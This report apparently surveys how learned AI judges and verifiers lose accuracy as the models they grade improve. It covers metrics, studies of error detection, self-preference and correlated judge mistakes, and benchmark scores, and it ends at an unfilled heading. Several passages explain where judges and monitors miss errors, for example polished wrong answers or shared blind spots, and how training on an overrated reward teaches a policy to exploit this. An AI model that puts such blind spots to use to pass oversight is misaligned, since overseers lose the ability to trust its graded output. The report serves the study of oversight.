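# Where AI Judges Fall Behind the Models They Judge

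## What learned judges are and how to tell that one has fallen behind

A learned judge is a trained AI model that scores, ranks or accepts the output of another AI model. Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, depend on such judges because these systems produce far more text than people can read and grade. The judge has to tell good output from bad, which can get harder as the models it judges keep improving. An error that was obvious in an older model's work may appear in a newer model's work as one plausible step in a long and mostly sound argument.

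The *policy*, or answering model, is the model being judged. The term comes from reinforcement learning, a training method in which a model produces outputs, receives a numerical reward for each, and shifts towards outputs that earn higher rewards. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) uses "policy" for the model in training. Here, the term covers any model whose answers or actions a judge assesses, because judges also grade finished models.

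### Three kinds of judge

A *preference model*, which many papers call a reward model, takes in a prompt and one answer and gives out a single number. To build one, developers collect pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a record of which answer a person (or another model) preferred. They add a small layer to a language model that turns its internal state at the end of the text into a score, and they train the whole on the pairs. The link between scores and preferences is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. If answer A scores r_A and answer B scores r_B, then

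P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B), where sigmoid(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)).

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A difference of 1 gives about 73%, and a difference of 2 about 88%. Training lowers the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the answer people chose. A pair in the right order with a margin of 1 has a loss of 0.31, while a pair in the wrong order with the same margin has a loss of 1.31, so most of the correction to the model comes from wrongly ordered pairs.

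A preference model's predictions depend only on the differences between scores. As Lambert points out, adding the same constant to every score changes no prediction. A score of 4 therefore means nothing by itself, and no score separates right answers from wrong ones. Given two wrong answers, the model still ranks one above the other.

An *LLM judge* is a general language model that developers prompt or fine-tune to grade answers in words. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) writes the pairwise form as a function that takes an instruction and two responses and returns the choice of one response. In the pointwise form, the judge grades one answer at a time. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) lists the inputs as the items, the criteria and sometimes a *reference answer*, which is a trusted solution to compare with the answer being graded. It lists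 the outputs as a result (a score, label or ranking), an explanation, and suggestions for improvement. The criteria often take the form of a *rubric*, a written list of points to look for, sometimes with marks for each. A well-known prompt for the chat benchmark MT-Bench tells the judge to compare two answers on qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth, to ignore their order and length, and to finish with A, B or a tie. The prompt mentions order and length because language models tend to favour an answer for its position or its length.

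A *verifier* has the narrower job of judging whether an answer is correct, regardless of what anyone would prefer. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu et al., 2025) studied the type now in common use, which reads a problem and a proposed solution, writes out its reasoning, and gives a verdict of "Correct" or "Incorrect". Older verifiers skip the reasoning and give either a probability that the final answer is right or a score for each step of the solution. Verifiers are not always clearly distinct from the other two kinds. The same language model can act as an LLM judge under one prompt and a verifier under another. A Bradley-Terry model trained on pairs of one correct and one incorrect solution still has the form of a preference model, although its labels are based on correctness.

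A *mechanical check*, such as running a program against its tests or having a computer check a formal proof, needs no learned judgement. Where such a check exists, it usually supplies the *ground truth*, the label against which researchers measure a judge. Elsewhere, the ground truth is a known answer or an expert's verdict. Ground truth can still depend partly on a learned judge. Zhou and colleagues used a program to compare final answers with the known solutions, but added a language model as a grader because the program sometimes rejected correct answers.

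### What developers use judges for

The oldest of the main uses of a learned judge is as a *training reward*. The policy writes an answer, the judge scores it, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. If the judge overrates certain kinds of answers, the policy learns to produce them.

Judges also *choose among samples*. A developer draws many answers to one problem and either keeps the one with the highest score or discards every answer that a verifier rejects. Zhou and colleagues did the latter with 64 answers per problem, and they call the resulting rise in the share of correct answers the verification gain. A bad judge does less lasting harm here because the policy doesn't change.

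In *grading benchmarks*, the judge decides how many of a model's answers pass, or how many break a safety policy, and those counts help people compare models and decide whether to release them. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) stresses that a score can change when someone replaces the judge, even if the answers stay the same.

*Checking conduct* means judging whether a model followed its rules. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), for instance, used language models to decide whether coding agents had gone beyond what they were allowed to do when reading files or altering the system they worked on. A company may also use a classifier to check a chatbot's replies for unsafe text before users see them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a survey of open problems in AI safety, warns against using such a monitor's output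 in training, since this can make the monitor less reliable.

*Scalable oversight* is research into procedures that let what *Confirmation bias* (2025) calls a weaker system reliably supervise a stronger one. Many proposals use AI systems as the overseers, and the *Singapore Consensus* lists the unverified alignment of those overseers as a core gap.

### Measuring a judge

For comparisons the usual measure is *pairwise accuracy*, the share of pairs in which the judge picks the better answer. Guessing gives 50%.

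Two rates measure how well a judge grades answers one at a time. The *acceptance rate for correct answers*, or true positive rate, is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts. The *error detection rate*, or true negative rate, is the share of wrong answers that it rejects. *Balanced accuracy* is the mean of the two. A judge that accepts every answer has rates of 100% and 0%, so its balanced accuracy is 50%, the same as random guessing would average.

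Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, hides this. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser et al., 2025) describes two judges that checked 1,000 responses, 83 of which were safety violations. The first judge caught 63 of the violations and wrongly flagged 133 harmless responses. The second caught 47 and wrongly flagged 69. The second judge has the higher plain accuracy, 90% to 85%, but the first has the higher balanced accuracy, 81% to 75%. A judge that flagged nothing would have a higher plain accuracy than either, at 92%.

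The distortion gets worse as the policy improves. Suppose a judge always accepts 95% of correct answers, but the share of errors it detects falls from 60% to 30% as the policy goes from being right 50% of the time to 90%. The judge's plain accuracy rises from 77.5% to 88.5% because there are fewer errors for it to miss. Its balanced accuracy falls from 77.5% to 62.5%, which better describes how the judge has changed.

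Collot and colleagues give a further reason to prefer balanced accuracy when a judge's task is to compare policies. The sum of the two rates minus 1, a statistic from medical testing called Youden's J, is the factor by which the judge shrinks real differences. With an acceptance rate of 90% and an error detection rate of 60%, J is 0.5. Two policies that are truly right 50% and 60% of the time will then appear to be right 65% and 70% of the time, which halves the gap between them. In 100,000 simulated cases of choosing among three judges, selecting by balanced accuracy found the best judge for ranking policies 75% of the time, compared with 68% for plain accuracy.

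Papers on AI judges use "false negative" in opposite senses, depending on an arbitrary choice of whether the good or the bad outcome counts as "positive". In *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small models as judges, a false negative is a correct solution that the judge rejects. In *UDHRBench* (2026), which tests judges on human rights violations, it is a violation that the judge misses. *Catching One in Five* (2026) likewise uses the term for defects missed by a judge of customer-facing agents. False positives are the more common error among the best judges in *SLMJury*, while false negatives are more common for three of the four judges in *UDHRBench*. In both cases, the judges let bad output through more often than they reject good output.

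The choice of positive class also affects the F1 score, which combines the share of that class a judge finds with the share of its assignments to that class that are right. On one error-detection task in *MathDebugger* (2025), F1 is 86.3 with correct answers as the positive class and 43.1 with errors as the positive class. To avoid ambiguity, the rest of this report uses *rejected correct answer* and *accepted wrong answer* in place of "false negative" and "false positive", whatever terms the original paper uses.

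*Cohen's kappa* measures agreement between two sets of labels, such as a judge's and a human's, after allowing for luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If a judge agrees with people on 85% of items and chance alone would give 70%, kappa is (0.85 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70) = 0.5, which means the judge is halfway between chance and perfect agreement. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) calls values from 0.4 to 0.6 "moderate" and values of 0.6 or more "substantial". Two of its judges agreed with each other on 70.4% of verdicts, but their kappa was only 0.225. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) found that raw agreement was higher than kappa for all 21 judges tested.

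Kappa has its own weakness when one label is rare. Suppose a judge and a human each flag two cases in a hundred, with no overlap. They agree on 96 of the hundred, but chance agreement is 96.08%, so kappa is slightly below zero. Something similar happened in *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR*, where one judge's kappa was 0.85 for improper file reading and −0.01 for tampering with the system, which the agents rarely did. A kappa near zero may therefore mean that the judge is useless or only that the offence is rare. Collot and colleagues would drop kappa altogether where the true answer is known. That seems right for mathematics, but for work that is harder to check, much of the evidence consists only of agreement with people.

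### Three meanings of "falling behind"

In the plainest sense, a judge has fallen behind when its accuracy is *near chance*. At a balanced accuracy of 50%, Youden's J is zero, and a good policy and a bad one receive the same measured score. How close to chance is too close depends partly on the size of the test. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to choose between proposals for AI safety research and scored their choices against experienced researchers' preferences. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 60% on 92 pairs. The standard error is about five percentage points, so that result is roughly two standard errors above chance.

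A judge may also be *worse than human experts*. Fable 5 was, since the estimated human agreement on the same pairs was 77%. The less consistent the experts are, the easier this standard is to meet. On PandaLM, a broad set of paired answers, Yang and colleagues found a kappa of 0.753 for the best judge and 0.920 for people. On a set of graded answers to technical questions, the best judge had 0.620 and people had 0.562. The best judge on the second set beat the human standard largely because that standard was low, so a developer who learned only that it had "reached human level" would trust it too much.

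In the last sense, a judge has fallen behind if its *accuracy drops as the policy gets stronger*, even if it is still high. Zhou and colleagues found this for error detection when they gave the same verifiers answers from weaker and stronger models. Researchers have to keep the judge and the problems fixed and change only the policy to see the drop, which most benchmarks do not do. The drop shows how much a new judge has to improve to match the old one's earlier accuracy, but it does not settle what will happen in practice, because developers replace their judges as well.

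These meanings come apart easily. Take two invented judges working in different fields, with balanced accuracy as the measure:

| | Answers from the weaker policy | Answers from the stronger policy | Human experts on the stronger policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics judge | 92% | 76% | 70% |
| Contract-law judge | 64% | 64% | 85% |

The physics judge is far above chance and more accurate than the experts, but its accuracy fell 16 points after a single improvement in the policy. Having physicists do its grading would, for now, make the grading worse. If the judge's accuracy falls another 16 points with the next policy, to 60%, physicists will be the better graders only if their own accuracy falls by less than 10 points. The contract-law judge has lost no accuracy, but it is clearly worse than a lawyer, so having lawyers do its grading would help immediately.

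## How judging accuracy depends on the problem, the answering model and the judge

The invented physics judge lost accuracy only because the policy changed. Real comparisons rarely isolate a single cause, but Zhou and colleagues came close by having 15 language models both solve problems and judge answers. Each model answered every problem and judged answers from all 15 models, including its own, without a reference answer. Fourteen were open-weight models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, and the fifteenth was OpenAI's GPT-4o. The problems came from 12 benchmarks and consisted of 2,347 mathematics problems, 1,196 multiple-choice questions on college-level knowledge, and 901 problems that require reasoning in ordinary language.

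Each model answered each problem 64 times, and its pass rate is the share of those answers that were correct. The difficulty score of a problem x is the average of the pass rates:

d(x) = (p_1(x) + p_2(x) + … + p_n(x)) / n,

where p_i(x) is the pass rate of model i. A high score therefore means an easy problem. The score also depends on which models are answering. A problem with a score of 0.2 was hard for these models and may be easy for a newer one. For the judging stage, the researchers kept eight of each model's 64 answers, four correct and four wrong where the model had produced enough of each.

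### Hard problems and rejected correct answers

Zhou and colleagues sorted the problems into four equal groups by difficulty. The acceptance rate for correct answers rose steadily from the hardest group to the easiest, in all three domains and across model families. Error detection had no clear trend, which is surprising, since one might expect mistakes to be harder to spot in hard problems.

Judges tend to grade an answer by solving the problem themselves and comparing results. On hard problems their own solutions are often wrong, so they reject correct answers that disagree with them. To see how common this was, the researchers had GPT-4.1-mini read the reasoning that GPT-4o wrote while judging 5,000 correct answers in each difficulty group. In the hard set, 39.1% of the wrongful rejections contained a mistake in the judge's own solution. Such mistakes are therefore a large cause, but most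 of the rejections remain unexplained, and the count itself relies on an AI judge.

A simplified judge shows why the two rates behave so differently. Suppose it does nothing except solve the problem and compare final answers. Let s be the chance that its own answer is right, and let c be the chance that the judge and the policy give the *same* wrong answer when both are wrong. Then

acceptance rate for correct answers = s,

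error detection rate = 1 − (1 − s) × c.

This judge accepts a wrong answer only when it has made the same mistake. Open-ended math problems have many possible wrong answers, so c, the chance that a mistaken judge reaches the same one, may be small. If c is 0.1 and s, the judge's chance of solving the problem, falls from 0.9 to 0.3, the share of correct answers it accepts falls from 90% to 30%, while the share of wrong answers it detects falls only from 99% to 93%.

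Multiple-choice questions leave less room for the judge and the policy to make different mistakes. On the hardest reasoning problems, some of which offered three options, Zhou and colleagues found balanced accuracy below 50%. With three options, a judge that always picks a wrong one rejects every correct answer. It also matches the policy's wrong answer about half the time, so it detects only half the errors and its balanced accuracy is 25%. With ten options, as in the knowledge questions, the same judge would score 44%, close enough to chance that the problem could easily go unnoticed.

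### Stronger policies and accepted errors

Real judges also read the policy's argument, and a good argument can mislead them. As the policy got stronger, the error detection rate fell substantially in all three domains and for nearly every judge, while the acceptance rate for correct answers rose slightly. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B caught 68% of the errors made by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those made by the much stronger Qwen3-32B.

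Strong models may make mistakes only on hard problems, so the researchers compared the policies on the same problems. They used only problems that every policy had answered wrongly at least once, and took one wrong answer from each policy per problem. The comparison is therefore fair, but the 17% applies to problems that even the best of these models sometimes got wrong, and it may not hold for mathematics in general.

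Faulty answer keys are harder to rule out. If the published answer is wrong, a policy that solves the problem correctly is marked wrong, and a judge that accepts the solution is marked as having missed an error. This would affect strong policies more often than weak ones. It could explain some of the fall, though a 51-point drop would require a great many faulty keys.

Zhou and colleagues begin their explanation with the kinds of mistake that different models make. On a counting problem, a weak model might give the number of cases as 12, then as 14 a few lines later, and then add 12 and 5 to get 18. A judge can reject that solution without knowing how to solve the problem. A strong model might overlook one case at the start and count all the others correctly. Each line then follows from the one before and the arithmetic is correct, but the total is wrong. To catch the error, the judge has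 to notice the missing case, which means working through the cases independently.

To look for this pattern, the researchers again used GPT-4.1-mini, this time to count three surface faults in 98,782 wrong answers: self-contradiction, basic mistakes of arithmetic or fact, and a missing final answer. These faults became rarer as the policy's ability rose. This fits the explanation but does not prove that the lack of surface faults caused the judges to fail. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) describes small verifiers that did worse than overlook an error. They repeated a proof's flawed reasoning word for word and approved it.

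### What a fall in error detection costs

Suppose a policy is right 90% of the time, and a judge that accepts 90% of correct answers filters its output. If p is the policy's accuracy, a the acceptance rate for correct answers and e the error detection rate, then the share of accepted answers that are correct is

p × a / (p × a + (1 − p) × (1 − e)).

The table applies this to 1,000 answers, using the two detection rates measured for Qwen2.5-72B.

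| | Judge detects 68% of errors | Judge detects 17% of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted | 810 | 810 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 32 | 83 |
| Share of accepted answers that are correct | 96.2% | 90.7% |
| Correct answers lost for each error removed | 1.3 | 5.3 |

In the first case the filter removes about two-thirds of the errors. In the second it raises accuracy by only 0.7 points and discards 90 correct answers to remove 17 wrong ones. The second judge is barely better than random selection, since accepting a random 90% of all answers would, on average, leave accuracy at 90%. If a developer used the second judge's verdicts as a training reward, 83 of the 100 wrong answers would earn the same reward as the correct answers it accepted.

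By the same arithmetic, filtering helps weak policies catch up with strong ones. Suppose a weaker policy is right 70% of the time and the judge still detects 68% of its errors. Filtering raises its accuracy to 86.8%, so a 20-point gap between the two policies shrinks to about 4. Zhou and colleagues found that on fairly easy mathematics problems, with GPT-4o as the filter, the gap between Gemma2-9B and the larger Gemma2-27B shrank from 10.3 points to 2.5. This helps companies trying to save money, since a small model with a good filter can nearly replace a bigger one, but it is a problem for anyone hoping to use judges to control the strongest models, because those models gain the least from filtering.

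### How much a more capable judge helps

Using a stronger model as the judge helps on average. Models that solved more problems also had higher balanced accuracy as judges, consistent with earlier results for paired answers on the benchmark JudgeBench. But Zhou and colleagues found that the benefit depended heavily on problem difficulty.

On problems of medium difficulty, with scores of 0.4 to 0.5, judging accuracy rose almost linearly with solving ability (correlation above 0.9), but much more slowly. In mathematics, a model that solved about 50% of these problems had a balanced accuracy of about 70% as a judge, while Qwen3-32B solved about 80% and reached about 75%.

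On hard mathematics problems, the benefit of being better at solving them levelled off. Qwen3-32B solved about 60% of those with scores of 0.2 to 0.3 and Qwen2.5-72B solved about 40%, yet both had a balanced accuracy of around 70% as judges. Zhou and colleagues think a judge becomes reliable only once its solving ability is fairly high, and that none of these models reached that level on hard problems.

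The easiest problems are the most informative because an inability to solve them can't explain judging errors. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solved nearly all of these problems, but their judging accuracy differed by about 10 points. The simplified judge described above would be almost perfect on them, but real judges were not, so a model that can solve a problem may still approve another model's wrong solution.

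Replacing the judge also helped little when the policy was strong. With strong policies in mathematics, filtering raised accuracy by at most about 10 points, and GPT-4o had only a small advantage over the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B.

### What a reference answer repairs

If a judge fails because it cannot solve the problem, one remedy is to give it the solution. Zhou and colleagues cite earlier research in which a judge's performance changed significantly depending on whether it could answer the question itself. In the simplified model, a trusted reference answer sets s to 1, and both kinds of error disappear. *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer* (Kranti and Vajjala, 2026) reports experiments in three languages that varied whether and where the reference appeared in the prompt. The title suggests that judges without a reference risk accepting too many wrong answers.

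A solution the judge writes itself is a poor substitute, because it contains whatever mistake the judge was going to make anyway. One of Zhou and colleagues' prompts told the judge to solve the problem before grading, and the main patterns they found persisted across prompts.

Even a trusted reference answer helps only if the judge defers to it. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) swapped in different reference answers and told judges to grade against them. The judges often didn't when the new reference conflicted with what they had learned in training. This matters because the main reason to supply a reference is to correct a judge's false beliefs, and a judge with a false belief has no easy way to tell a bad reference from a good one that contradicts it. The judges may have had reason to resist the swapped references, which were artificial and sometimes looked implausible, but the same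 resistance could lead them to reject correct ones.

Nobody can write a reference answer for a problem that only the model being judged can solve, and these are the problems where developers need references most. How much references help therefore depends on the field. They suit benchmark questions with known answers but are of little use for judging a new research proposal.

### Do the findings hold for newer models?

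Zhou and colleagues' models are old by late-2026 standards. GPT-4o came out in 2024, and most of the others are about as old or slightly newer. Their main results also come from judges that reason only briefly before giving a verdict. As a check, they tested versions of Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B that reason at length. Both still accepted fewer correct answers on hard problems and detected fewer errors when the answering model was stronger, although detection fell less sharply, from high rates to middling ones. The only new pattern was that these judges caught errors more often on easy problems than on hard ones.

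*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) is the closest thing to a replication, and covers 37 models and nine benchmarks. Like the worked example, it measures how much filtering raises accuracy. It also compares judges that are the same model as the policy, from the same family, or from a different family, which Zhou and colleagues did not do.

Reasoning training made Qwen models better judges of other families' answers, but they accepted more errors than before when judging their own, and the gain from filtering shrank. Lu and colleagues suggest that part of the reason is harmless. Qwen3 models showed signs of checking their own work in 96% of their answers, compared with 1–2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models, so there were fewer errors left that a second check by the same model could catch.

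Neither study includes a frontier reasoning model from 2026. A more recent review, *Checking the Checkers* (2026), reports that general language models lose about 20 points of accuracy on hard items when they act as verifiers, while the best systems lose 8. Newer judges probably have the same weaknesses in a milder form when they judge the same older policies. But they may not keep pace with new policies, and the 17% figure should not be read as an estimate for any current pair of models.

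### Shared mistakes

Lu and colleagues' results also cast some doubt on the most striking number in the earlier study. Qwen2.5-72B's error detection fell from 68% to 17% when the policy changed from a Llama model to a Qwen model, which was stronger but also more closely related to the judge. Lu and colleagues found that judges accept more wrong answers from models in their own family and, even across families, from policies whose solutions resemble their own. This similarity cannot explain the whole pattern, since detection fell for nearly all judges, but it may have exaggerated the drop for Qwen2.5-72B.

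In the simplified model, kinship raises c, the chance that judge and policy make the same mistake. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) introduces a measure of this kind of similarity. It has the same form as Cohen's kappa, but its observed agreement is the probability that two models choose the same option on a multiple-choice question, averaged over all questions. Its chance agreement is the level two unrelated models would reach, given how often each is right. When both models are wrong, the score rises only if they choose the same wrong option.

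They then had nine judges mark open-ended answers from 39 models as right or wrong, without a reference answer. Judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct, compared with 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice versions of the questions, where the true scores were known, Llama-3.1-70B scored 51% and Qwen2.5-7B scored 41%. Similar models also tend to have similar ability, so the researchers controlled for accuracy. The correlation between similarity and marks fell but remained significant for all nine judges, ranging from 0.35 to 0.65.

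Goel and colleagues compared each of 130 models with models of similar accuracy from other developers, and found that the more accurate models made more similar mistakes. If that trend continues, choosing a judge from another company will give less protection against shared mistakes as models improve. The evidence covers models available by early 2025 on two multiple-choice benchmarks, and the correlation doesn't establish a cause.

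### Self-preference

*Verification Mirage* (2026) tested six models on medical questions about images. Each model judged the same set of wrong answers, some of them its own, without being told which model had written them. After adjusting for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each error was, all six models had higher odds of accepting a wrong answer when it was their own, by a factor of 2.32 to 8.53. A judge that accepts half of other models' errors would then accept 70% to 90% of its own.

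Evidence that models favor their own answers is more mixed on matters of taste. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied 20 models on 100 everyday requests, such as how to clean a showerhead. A model that prefers its own answer may have written the better one, so they compared only answers of nearly equal quality, whose average scores from GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro differed by no more than 0.25 on a ten-point scale. Each model saw every pair in both orders, and a choice counted only if the model picked the same answer both times. The researchers then subtracted a baseline, which was how often the model picked a given answer in both orders when neither answer was its own.

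Of 20 models, eight favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three showed no significant bias. More capable models were not reliably fairer. LongCat-Flash-Chat, from the Chinese company Meituan, firmly chose its own answer in 74% of pairs against a baseline of 43%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 19% against a baseline of 42%. Some of the models were poor judges, but among the 13 that could reliably tell a much better answer from a much worse one, six still favoured their own answers and five favoured those of other models.

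The method's weak point is that two other language models decided which answers were equally good. In a check on deliberately close cases, they agreed with three human experts 80% of the time on whether two answers were equal in quality. The contrast with the medical results still suggests that a model may rate its own style lower and yet miss its own mistakes, because the reasoning that produced a wrong answer also makes it look right. Missing mistakes matters far more when the judge is supervising a stronger AI. A prompt that makes the judge compare answers on five separate qualities reduced self-preference by an average of 31.5% in the four strongly biased models the researchers tested, but there is little reason to expect it to supply knowledge the judge lacks.

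### Why more judges add little

If one judge has blind spots, a panel of judges from different companies might cover them. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested this with nine models from seven families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither, and the majority view of 100 people served as ground truth. The number of independent judges that a panel is worth is

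n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ),

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the panel was worth 2.18 independent judges. However many similar judges one added, the figure could never exceed about 2.6.

The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and its best single member was right 71.8% of the time. Nine independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong on 9% of items. Some of those apparent errors may be reasonable readings of sentences on which people disagree, but Kohli found an equally low effective number of independent judges, 2.0, on a test of choosing the better of two answers.

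*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that ten open-weight judges are equivalent to 3.51 independent ones. Two judges that differed only in the random seed used in training had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 for different models. Using different models therefore reduces shared error, but a good deal remains.

Asking the same judge repeatedly has the same problem. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) explains why by giving each wrong answer its own chance of being accepted, whereas most calculations use one fixed rate for the judge. The judge in the worked example accepts 83% of errors. If every wrong answer had an 83% chance of passing each check, only 16% would pass ten checks in a row, and only 35% of correct answers would. But if 83% of wrong answers fall in the judge's blind spot and always pass, 83% will get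 through however many times it checks. A single round of judging cannot distinguish these cases, but a developer can do so by running repeated checks on the policy's own mistakes. Planted errors or another model's errors may miss the blind spots that the judge and the policy share.

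## What general judge benchmarks show, domain by domain

Developers choosing a judge usually start with its score on a public benchmark. Zhou and colleagues varied both the judge and the policy, but these benchmarks keep the answers fixed and vary only the judge, so they are good for showing whether judges have improved and at what kind of work. JudgeBench is aimed mainly at LLM judges, while RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench are aimed mainly at preference models.

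### How JudgeBench works

Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) wanted *JudgeBench* to contain pairs of answers in which one is right, the other is wrong, and style doesn't reveal which is which. They had GPT-4o answer each question several times and graded the answers against the known solution. They dropped questions where the answers were all right or all wrong, and for the rest they paired a correct answer with an incorrect one. They reasoned that a model that can't answer a question consistently will also struggle to tell its own right and wrong answers apart. They used GPT-4o-mini to check the grading a second time and remove answers marked wrong only because of their format.

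Of the 350 pairs, 154 are on college-level knowledge, 98 on reasoning puzzles, 56 on mathematics and 42 on competitive programming. The judge sees each pair twice, with the order of the answers swapped, and is marked correct only if it picks the correct answer both times, or picks it once and calls a tie the other time. A judge that picked an answer at random each time would therefore score about 25%, while one that picked at random the first time and kept the same answer after the swap would score about 50%.

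| Judge | Knowledge | Reasoning | Mathematics | Coding | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50.6% | 54.1% | 75.0% | 59.5% | 56.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62.3% | 66.3% | 66.1% | 64.3% | 64.3% |
| o1-preview | 66.2% | 79.6% | 85.7% | 85.7% | 75.4% |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 63.0% | 69.4% | 83.9% | 83.3% | 70.6% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 67.5% | 89.8% | 87.5% | 100% | 80.9% |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B (preference model) | 59.7% | 66.3% | 83.9% | 50.0% | 64.3% |

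The o3-mini results date from early 2025 and the others from 2024. Knowledge was the weakest domain for every LLM judge in the table. Extra reasoning raised o3-mini's score by 20 points on puzzles and 17 on coding, but by less than five on knowledge. Reasoning longer lets a judge rework a puzzle but doesn't give it facts it never learned. The gain in mathematics was also small, at two pairs out of 56.

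Preference models had a different weak spot, which was coding. Of the five that Tan and colleagues tested, four scored exactly 50% and the fifth scored 55%. Since a preference model scores each answer separately, the order of the answers doesn't affect its choice, and guessing would give 50%.

LLM judges also struggled with coding. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 88% of the coding problems but picked the right solution in only 64% of the pairs. Gemini 1.5 Pro solved 64% and picked correctly in 26%. In mathematics, most judges did better at judging than at solving. Solving and judging scores have different chance levels, so a small gap between them means little, but the coding gap is large, and chance levels can't explain why the judging scores are lower. The evidence is still weak because there were only 42 coding pairs. CodeJudgeBench, a later benchmark, covers only coding.

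### JudgeBench scores in 2026

The newest scores come from Norman and colleagues, who ran 21 judges on JudgeBench in March and April 2026. They report 96.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 95.6% for Claude Opus 4.6, 92.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 81.2% for GPT-5.4. GPT-4o scored 66.7%, ten points more than when JudgeBench launched, probably because the scoring was more lenient. Each judge saw each pair once, and the percentages appear to leave out pairs it called ties.

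The leading scores remain high under a stricter count. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 had kappas of 0.84 and 0.88, which correspond to agreement on about 92% and 94% of all pairs if chance agreement is 50%. Swapping the order within each pair changed only about 2% of their verdicts, compared with 38% for GPT-4o-mini.

Norman and colleagues give no scores by domain, but the overall score limits how low some of them could be. At 94% overall, Claude Opus 4.6 made about 22 mistakes. Even if all of them were on knowledge questions, it would have got 86% of those right, far more than any judge did in 2024 or early 2025. The overall score doesn't narrow down the coding score much, because 22 mistakes could account for about half of the 42 coding pairs.

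Every model with a separate reasoning phase ran with that phase switched off or tightly limited, so long reasoning during judging can't explain these scores. The newer models may be able to answer more of the questions themselves. Some may also have been trained on the questions, as JudgeBench has been public since 2024.

### Preference models on RewardBench 2

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) lowers the score a judge can expect from guessing to 25% by offering one good answer and three bad ones. About 70% of the 1,865 prompts are unpublished questions from real chatbot users. The answers come from 20 models or from people.

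Five of the six domains use this format. Factuality tests whether the judge detects false statements. Precise instruction following tests whether it detects a broken constraint, such as "Answer without the letter u". Mathematics covers wrong solutions, and safety covers mishandled requests. In the focus domain, the bad answers address a slightly different question from the one asked. The sixth domain, ties, has questions with many right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A good preference model should score every right answer above every wrong one, without scoring any right answer much higher than another.

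| Judge | Factuality | Precise instructions | Mathematics | Safety | Focus | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 84.6 | 66.3 | 77.6 | 96.7 | 98.4 | 81.2 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 74.1 | 41.9 | 69.9 | 96.4 | 90.3 | 86.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (LLM judge) | 75.5 | 61.9 | 89.8 | 88.1 | 80.5 | 81.1 |
| Claude Opus 4 (LLM judge) | 82.7 | 41.9 | 74.9 | 89.5 | 86.2 | 83.7 |

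All 21 of the leading models that Malik and colleagues list scored lowest on precise instruction following, even though these instructions are easy to check. A person can see whether an answer contains the letter u, and the researchers labeled the answers with short programs. The judges probably fail because an answer that breaks the constraint is otherwise as good as one that keeps it. A developer can avoid the problem by checking the constraint with a program, but there is often no program that can check factuality.

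The top score has hardly risen since. *Skill-RM* (2026), a method for turning a general language model into a judge, scored 85.0% overall with Qwen3.5-27B, compared with 84.1% for Skywork's 2025 model.

### RM-Bench and the pull of style

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tests whether preference models respond to content or to polish. In one example, a preference model gave a correct one-sentence explanation of Schrödinger's cat a score of 4.48. Changing "superposition" to "entanglement" made the sentence wrong but lowered the score only to 4.47. A longer version with the same mistake scored 4.66, higher than the correct answer.

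RM-Bench has 1,327 prompts in chat, code, mathematics and safety. GPT-4o wrote nearly all the answers, and an uncensored model wrote the harmful ones. Each right or wrong answer comes in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting such as headings and lists. Comparing every right version with every wrong version gives nine comparisons per prompt. The styles match in three of them, the right answer has the more elaborate style in another three, and the wrong answer does in the remaining three.

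In 2024 the best preference model, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, averaged 95.7% accuracy on safety, 69.5% on chat, 60.6% on mathematics and 54.5% on code. When the wrong answer had the more elaborate style, its accuracy was 46.6% across all domains, 28.4% in mathematics and 30.7% in code.

Preference models have improved greatly on this test. *Skill-RM* lists the 2025 version of the Skywork model, also with 8 billion parameters, at 92.8% overall, up from 70.1%. The overall score is the plain average of the three style conditions, so even with perfect scores on the other two, the new model must be right at least 78% of the time when style favours the wrong answer. The overall score is also the average of the four domains, so no domain can be below 71%, and accuracy on code and mathematics is no longer close to chance on these answers.

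### How well scores predict usefulness in training

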